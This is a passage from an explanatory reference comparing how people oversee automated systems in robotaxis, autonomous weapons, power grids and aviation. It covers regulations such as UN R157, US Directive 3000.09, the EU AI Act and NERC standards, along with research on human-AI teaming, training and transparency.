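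Remote assistance for robotaxis only partly fits this scheme. Firlej and Taeihagh describe remote operators who monitor cars and take over when necessary. But Waymo's assistants answer questions, and the car's software determines whether to follow the answers, so most of the control lies in the car's design.

The table compares four sets of rules that apply to the settings in this reference.

| Rules | Who has a duty or power | What they must be able to do | Time |
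|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 157, for automated lane keeping | Driver | Resume driving on request | Normally at least 10 seconds before the car starts to stop by itself |
| US Directive 3000.09, for autonomous weapons | Commanders and operators | Exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force | No fixed figure |
| EU AI Act, Article 14, for high-risk AI | People assigned to oversee the system | Understand, disregard, override or stop it | No fixed figure |
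| North American grid standards | Certified operators and their companies | Bring the grid back within its limits | At most 30 minutes for the most critical limits |

### Ten seconds for drivers

UN Regulation No. 157 covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads. It originally allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and an amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h in January 2023. The car must check that the driver is in the seat, wearing a seat belt and available to respond. If the driver ignores a take-over request, the car must normally wait at least 10 seconds before it begins to stop, though it can begin at once after a severe failure.

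At 130 km/h a car covers 361 metres in 10 seconds. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, it needs another

$$\frac{36.1^2}{2 \times 4} \approx 163 \text{ metres}$$

to stop. To give the full warning and then stop gently in front of a blocked lane, it would have to detect the blockage about 520 metres away, which is further than most car sensors can reliably see. The 10 seconds therefore suit events that the car can predict, such as the end of the stretch of road where the system works. When a collision is imminent, the regulation requires the car to brake or swerve without waiting for the driver.

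Many take-over experiments give drivers seven seconds to avoid an obstacle, but a car that complies with the regulation should not depend on its driver to do that. The experiments are therefore more useful for measuring how well people drive after a request and how many fail to respond in time. In the Department for Transport's study, an estimated one in 17 of the London drivers playing Tetris would have needed more than 10 seconds. A car that met the rule would then probably make an unnecessary stop on a motorway, which is also dangerous.

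A broader UN regulation would cover automated driving, including vehicles without a driver. A UN working group agreed on a draft in January 2026, and the forum responsible for vehicle rules planned to vote on it in June. The draft relies mainly on indirect control. It would require manufacturers to present a structured argument, with evidence, that their system is safe. The United States does not apply UN vehicle regulations and has its own federal and state rules.

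### Judgement over weapons

The US Department of Defense reissued Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons, in January 2023. It still requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that commanders and operators intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or request further instructions. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and before the armed forces receive them.

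Some weapons are exempt from this senior review, including supervised systems that defend crewed bases and ships against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. The exemption is reasonable because a crew that had to approve every shot might be killed before it finished. But it also covers some of the situations in which operators have the least time to notice a mistake. Patriot was doing much the same job as these systems when it shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

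The most relevant rule for uncrewed wingmen concerns lost communications. The 2012 version of the directive prohibited semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from choosing new targets by themselves if the link failed. Under such a rule, a wingman that lost contact could still attack a radar its pilot had already selected, but not a second one it found afterward.

A swarm can require more decisions than one operator can make carefully. If 20 armed drones each propose a target within the same minute, the operator has three seconds per target, which is enough time to approve it but hardly enough to judge it. The directive sets no minimum time per decision and no maximum number of drones per operator.

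Civil aviation law has been stricter. The US rules for small drones that took effect in 2016 allow a pilot to fly only one at a time without a waiver, which limits fan-out to one regardless of how autonomous the drones are.

### Electricity in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI to design it so that people can oversee it. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop the system safely. The organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

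Of the four settings, only power grids fall directly under this article. The Act excludes AI used exclusively for military purposes and leaves cars to separate vehicle legislation. AI is high-risk under the Act if it is a safety component in the supply of electricity. Software that automatically disconnects equipment to prevent damage would probably qualify. A program that suggests ways to reroute power is a less clear case, because an operator checks its suggestions and the grid can run without the program. The first version of GridOptions might not count as AI under the Act, since it searches through options and does not learn from data.

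These duties were originally to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest.

Grid operators can meet the requirement for a stop function by switching off an AI adviser, but they must then keep the grid running and do the adviser's work themselves. After using the software every day for five years, they might not dare to switch it off. Effective oversight of grids therefore depends on practice without the software, which Article 14 does not explicitly require.

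### Certified grid operators

In North America, people who direct the high-voltage grid in real time must hold a NERC certificate, which they earn by passing an exam and keep valid through further training. EU rules also require transmission system operators to train and certify their control-room staff. The other three sets of rules in the table don't require a comparable qualification, although air forces have their own requirements for pilots.

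NERC's reliability standards also include deadlines. If the grid exceeds a limit whose violation could cause cascading failures, operators have at most 30 minutes to bring it back within that limit. They must also make sure that someone or something assesses the state of the grid at least every 30 minutes. In Ohio in 2003, assessments at that interval would have revealed the first lost line by about 15:35, provided the assessment software was working. Operators would then have had roughly half an hour to act before the failures spread out of control.

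An operator certified to run a grid may not be able to tell good AI advice from bad. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government research centre, offers simulator training that counts towards NERC certification. Trainers have paused during exercises to ask questions that measure operators' situation awareness. PNNL is also working on training in AI literacy. If such a course included some wrong simulated advice, trainers could measure how often operators notice it, which the evaluation of GridOptions did not do.

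## Which lessons carry over from one setting to another

Problems tend to carry over between settings more reliably than solutions do, because the problems come from the limits of human attention. Grid operators train on simulators much as airline pilots do, but what works in a cockpit may not work in a control room or a car. Whether a solution carries over depends on how much time people have, how well trained they are, whether the machine can stop, and whether an enemy is trying to make it fail.

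### Whether results can be pooled

A result can carry over only if the studies behind it measured the same kind of thing. *Same Team Label, Different Evidence* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked this for 86 papers on human-AI teaming. Based on surface details such as titles and abstracts, 74 of them looked like core evidence, meaning direct evidence about an identifiable arrangement of people and AI. After reading the full papers, the researchers removed 36 of the 74 from that group and added 4 of the other 12.

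In one medical study, doctors reviewed videos of lesions with and without AI support. In another, doctors and nurses worked in simulated four-person intensive-care teams alongside an AI agent. Both count as human-AI teaming, but only the second can show how AI changes the way people work with each other. The evaluation of GridOptions, the Dutch tool for rerouting power, has the same limit as the first study. Operators used it one at a time, so the results can't show whether a whole shift would accept a bad plan more readily than one person would.

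Only 20 of the 86 papers specified who could see the AI's output. This matters in a control room because colleagues can question advice only if they see it, though they may also all accept it.

Shi and colleagues suggest comparing settings on five points before pooling their results: who can overrule the AI, who has which expertise, how long people work together, who sees the output and what is at stake. For example, a commuter and an airline pilot can both overrule an autopilot, but they differ in expertise, and the pilot usually has a colleague watching the same instruments.

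The researchers chose papers to cover many different arrangements, so the share that dropped out is not an estimate for the whole field. Sorting the papers also required judgement. Before a final review settled disagreements, one pair of coders agreed on the human arrangement in only 9 of 16 papers, and another pair in 7 of 15. Two language models, working without the full texts, classified 53 of the papers unanimously across four runs, but 17 of those classifications differed from the researchers'. An automated literature review could therefore look consistent and still combine studies that don't belong together.

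### Five types of team

*What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) sorts 54 experiments from 53 papers by how team members depend on each other, whether they can swap roles, who leads and how they communicate. Five combinations of these features occurred at least three times.

| Type | How it works | Example | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | AI recommends, then one person decides | Naming the object in a picture | 18 |
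| Ad hoc dependency | Three or more members with different roles work together and share leadership | Reconnaissance flight with an AI navigator, a pilot and a photographer | 11 |
| Ad hoc forced dependency | One person leads one AI, and each needs the other | Cooking game in which each does different steps | 6 |
| Paired equanimity | One person and one AI share the same role | Scoring goals in a video game | 4 |
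| Group equanimity | Three or more members share the same role | Answering quiz questions | 3 |

The other 12 studies fitted none of these types. Hughes and Habli doubt that findings transfer between types, even when two studies each have one person and one AI. GridOptions resembles the AI assistant type, while a pilot with one wingman is closer to forced dependency. A finding about how quiz players share leadership would be of little use in either case.

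Only seven of the 53 papers (13%) were about aviation, the military or space. None were about road traffic or power grids, although three used *Rocket League*, a video game in which players drive cars to play football. Three of the seven were about ad hoc dependency teams, one was about a pair with the same role, and three were about teams that matched none of the five types. The true share of military and aviation research is probably higher, because the search covered only papers with "human-AI team" in the title or keywords and would have missed many on "human-autonomy teaming".

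The AI had an advisory role in 32 of the studies, but people had one in only four. In remote assistance for robotaxis, a person advises and the car's software decides. Most research on over-reliance is about whether people accept bad advice from machines, but in Austin a Waymo car drove past a school bus after its software accepted bad advice from a person. Robotaxi designers therefore also need to calibrate how far the machine relies on the human, and the experiments offer little guidance on this.

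### Aviation's warning about partial automation

In 2016 Stephen Casner, Edwin Hutchins and Donald Norman, who study how people use technology, warned that partly automated cars would repeat problems aviation had met decades earlier. Norman (2016) summarises their argument in *The Challenges of Partially Automated Driving* and traces it back to Bainbridge: automation that nearly always works lulls people into inattention. Airline pilots can take minutes to understand a fault, but they usually have those minutes at cruising altitude, about 10 kilometres up. Norman thinks a driver needs at least 10 seconds and may have only a fraction of a second. He therefore calls it misguided to require drivers to be ready to take over.

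Even several minutes may not be enough to understand a fault after automation disconnects. *Driving aviation forward*, by Banks, Plant and Stanton, describes the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft stalled and crashed into the Atlantic. The crew had a little over four minutes to work out what was wrong. If trained pilots can fail to understand a fault in four minutes, it is unreasonable to expect an ordinary driver to understand one in seven seconds.

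Some failures are also alike across settings. *What Do We Tell the Drivers?* (Casner and Hutchins, 2019) describes a 1988 airline crash in which the crew forgot to set the wing flaps before take-off and the system that should have warned them was not working. Fourteen people died. FirstEnergy's operators similarly relied on broken alarms before the 2003 blackout.

Later evidence from cars supports the prediction that drivers would stop paying attention. In September 2026, a member of the US Congress urged regulators to act over drivers asleep in Teslas (Claims Journal, *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers*, 2026). In a survey, transport specialists ranked misuse of driver assistance and distraction by in-car features as the biggest risks to road safety (Reuters, *Misuse of driver-assistance systems biggest risk to road safety, survey finds*, 2026). Neither source measures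 how often drivers misuse the systems.

It is less clear that partial automation makes driving more dangerous overall. IIHS (2024) found little evidence that it prevents crashes and called it a convenience feature, like heated seats. That finding would also fit if partial automation prevents some crashes but driver inattention causes about as many others.

Aviation's remedy was to teach pilots how the automation worked, how it affected their attention, and how to work with it as a fallible partner. Casner and Hutchins point out that the US airline crash rate stayed flat from 1983 to 1996, while advanced autopilots spread to about half the fleet, and fell only after airlines adopted this training. The timing suggests that the training helped, but warning systems that compare an aircraft's position with a terrain map also spread in the late 1990s and may explain part of the drop.

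They propose that drivers learn similar things, and cite a survey in which 11% of drivers said they would consider napping, reading a newspaper or watching a film while a motorway driving system was on. But airlines select their pilots, test them repeatedly and can stop them from flying, while someone who borrows a neighbour's car may not even know which automated functions it has.

Pilots' roles are also more clearly defined than drivers'. The US Federal Aviation Administration defines what the pilot flying and the pilot monitoring must do, but Banks and colleagues found no such definitions for the driver of an automated car. The SAE levels describe what the technology does and leave the driver's role open to interpretation. *Unsafe At Any Level* (Canellas and Haga, 2020) calls the levels of automation used by US regulators a liability for design and regulation. A Jaguar Land Rover safety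 engineer who had worked at Airbus told Shift Magazine (2021) that the two settings were "not comparable".

Aviation's warning about automation applies to cars, perhaps even more than to aircraft, but car makers can't rely on aviation's training to solve the problem. They have better reason to copy the automatic protections, such as braking that works whether or not the driver understands the system.

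The 2016 paper also wrongly described an Airbus crash at a 1988 air show as a fight for control between the crew and the automation. Norman later corrected this, because the captain had deliberately flown low and slowly, which left the plane unable to clear the trees. The paper's argument does not depend on the example, but designers should be cautious about borrowed stories. An engineer who designed a system to prevent such a fight would have been solving a problem that did not cause the crash.

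### Training with the machine

Pilots of uncrewed wingmen, remote assistants and grid operators all work for organisations that can require training. Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025), in *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, tested what kind of training might work. In a simulation, 60 university students and staff each flew a surveillance aircraft alongside one that an AI agent controlled. They had to identify targets, and could earn extra points by identifying the weapons of hostile targets, which required flying within range of those weapons. The agent's aircraft could withstand more damage.

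One group of 20 read a six-page document about how the agent made decisions and what it did well or badly. Another played a practice round with the agent. The third learned only how to give it commands. Everyone then played four rounds of four minutes.

| | Document | Practice round | Commands only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 1,287 | 1,295 | 1,275 |
| Standard deviation | 140 | 253 | 236 |
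| Correct answers about the agent, out of 3 | 1.85 | 1.84 | 1.50 |

The two prepared groups more often gave the dangerous job to the sturdier aircraft. The third group began to do the same in later rounds, so preparation mainly helped people find this strategy sooner.

The document also made people cautious. A participant who identified every target and left all the danger to the agent scored about 1,300 points. To score higher, the participant had to finish early, which required taking some risks too. People who had practised were more willing to let the agent set its own priorities, but they reported more effort and frustration. Bowers and colleagues recommend combining a document with guided practice and free experimentation.

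The average scores barely differed, but with 20 people per group, the experiment was probably too small to detect a true difference of 100 points. The difference in correct answers was not statistically significant either. Nearly all the participants had at some time played video games for more than five hours a week, so professional operators might respond differently.

Knowledge of other systems sometimes seemed to hinder people. In the two prepared groups, people with experience of AI or machine learning averaged 1.45 correct answers, compared with 2.11 for the rest. Those with experience may have expected the agent to behave like systems they already knew.

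Training is therefore a good candidate to carry over from aviation to wingmen, control rooms and remote assistance, although this study showed a change in strategy but no improvement in results. The agent also followed the same rules throughout, so the study did not test how people adapt after a software update. Private drivers can realistically be given much less training. Casner and Hutchins cite two studies in which even simple introductory advice had lasting effects on how drivers used automation. Such advice is worth giving, but it can't replace regular practice with failures.

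### Showing more of what the machine is doing

Part of the case for transparency comes from airline cockpits, where pilots often could not tell what the automation was doing or would do next. Designers now want to show drivers, drone operators and grid staff more of what their machines are doing.

Participants in the surveillance experiment wanted to know how the agent chose its targets and route, and what it was good at. Most found the two formulas behind its priorities too complicated to use during the game. More information was useful only when people could use it to make a decision in the time they had.

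That time varies widely between settings. At 240 words a minute, a 12-word explanation takes three seconds to read. In the earlier example of a car approaching a barrier, the driver had 4.25 seconds before he had to brake, so reading would leave him 1.25 seconds to check the road, decide and move his foot. A grid operator with 10 minutes to relieve an overloaded line would hardly notice the delay.

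A display also can't show an error that the machine hasn't detected. In the simulator experiment in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), a car followed a path towards a collision with a motorcycle and gave no warning, as if its perception had failed. A screen showing every object the car had detected might reveal that the motorcycle was missing, but only to a driver who was also watching the road. The researchers had told participants that the system might make such mistakes, but many drivers don't know that this can happen.

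In combat, frequent reports from a wingman also give the enemy more radio signals to detect, so the pilot might do better to know the wingman's plan in advance and receive a message only when it changes.

The principle of transparency carries over to all four settings, but designers have to decide for each one what to show and when. They also have to test what happens when that information is wrong. In Scielzo and Lin's study, misleading confidence scores made pilots less accurate, and a grid operator could likewise be misled by a wrong forecast shown with high confidence.

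### Letting the division of work change

Military drones and aircraft offer many ways to shift work between person and machine. In the surveillance experiment, the agent could choose its own priorities, the participant could set them, or the participant could direct the aircraft point by point. All three groups spent more than 70% of the time in the mode where the participant set the priorities. The amount of control had no significant effect on scores, and some participants never gave a command.

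However, seven people directed the agent's aircraft in such detail that they neglected their own. They often became overwhelmed, took heavy damage or failed a round. Fighter pilots will have the same temptation in a much harder job. A wingman could reduce the risk by returning to its assigned task after carrying out a detailed order, so the pilot doesn't have to remember to release it.

In cars, changing who is in control is often the dangerous part. In an emergency, a change of control helps only if the person taking over can understand the situation and act in the time available. A driver with seven seconds' warning often can't, while a grid operator facing an overload usually has several minutes. Adjustable autonomy therefore carries over well from drones to wingmen and to slower grid problems. In cars, it suits changes of control that the software can predict, such as when leaving a motorway.

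There is no consensus in aviation on whether the pilot or the automation should have final authority. Banks and colleagues contrast "hard" automation, which can overrule the pilot, with "soft" automation, which the pilot can override. They associate the hard kind with Airbus and the soft kind with Boeing. Airbus aircraft had more of the accidents that involved a mismatch between pilot and automation, while Boeing aircraft had more of the other accidents. Banks and colleagues found no evidence that either approach was better overall.

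Cars already combine systems the driver can override, such as adaptive cruise control, with systems that are always active, such as anti-lock brakes. The choice between them probably depends more on the task than on the industry, as the earlier comparison of automatic ground collision avoidance with take-over requests suggests.

### Preparing for lost contact and overload

Every human-autonomy team needs a plan for when the person can't help, because the link has failed or too many problems have come up at once. Robotaxis use the simplest plan, which is to stop somewhere safe and wait.

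A car can fall back on stopping whenever there is doubt, because a false alarm may delay its passengers by just a few minutes. A grid can't stop, and the nearest equivalent is to cut off some customers. If a grid serving 10 million customers cuts off 5% of them by mistake, half a million lose power. Grid engineers therefore have to treat this fallback as a last resort and put more effort into avoiding the need for it.

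Fighter wingmen and military drones need a fallback that the enemy can't predict. Random behavior would confuse the enemy, but also the machine's own pilot. One compromise is to choose the fallback secretly before each flight. For example, a wingman that loses contact could fly to one of four meeting points. The pilot would know which one, but an enemy who could ambush only one point and had no other clue would guess correctly a quarter of the time. The advantage lasts only until the enemy sees where the wingman is heading. On a public road, the fallback should be predictable, because other drivers are safer if they can tell what a stopping car will do.

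Planning for overload carries over more easily. After the San Francisco power cut, Waymo arranged to tell its whole fleet about an outage so that fewer cars would request help. A drone swarm could similarly combine 20 reports of jamming into one, and a control room could group alarms that have a common cause. In each setting, machines should demand less from people when people are busiest. Queueing theory and individual incidents support this principle. However, the surveillance experiment never cut the link to the agent, and designers still have to test each fallback in the setting where they will use it.

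### Whether "team" is the right word

People who favour the word "team" think it leads to better designs. Chen and colleagues argue that, as AI advances, machines must act as teammates rather than mere tools. An engineer who thinks of a wingman as a teammate may be more likely to ask what the pilot needs to know about its plans. Interdependence analysis makes this kind of question explicit.

Casner and Hutchins include the idea of a human-automation team among the changes that made flying safer. But the same training also reminded pilots that they were responsible for the flight and that automation was their tool, so we can't tell from the safety record whether thinking of automation as a teammate works better than thinking of it as a tool.

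Hughes and Habli question how much of the research should be called teaming. If a teammate must be more than a tool and have a role of its own, 25 of their 54 studies (46%) would no longer count. They note that one could, with some generosity, describe even a calculator in the language of teams, but they doubt that this helps. They also want clearer definitions because regulators need to know what they are overseeing, and because vague roles can create "responsibility gaps", where nobody is clearly accountable for harm.

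In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) criticize a different phrase, "human in the loop". They argue that it makes AI decision systems sound safe without explaining what the person does, much as greenwashing makes a product sound good for the environment. They mention the language of teamwork only briefly, noting that "collaboration" can make machines seem human, but their objection also applies to "team" when a company uses the word to reassure people.

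In a review of more than 100 studies, people and AI together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. The combination might still do better than the person alone, so the result is a reason to measure the benefit of teaming, not to abandon it. Wilson and colleagues recommend examining what the person can see, when they can intervene and whether intervening has any effect. Asking those questions would have exposed the weakness of Uber's arrangement in Tempe, where the operator could take the wheel at any time but the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact.

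The word "team" is probably useful when engineers are working out what people and machines need from each other, but not in laws, contracts and accident reports. If an investigator wrote that a human-AI team had driven past the school bus in Austin, the report would leave out that Waymo had designed the software to request help, that a human assistant gave a wrong answer, and that the software acted on it.
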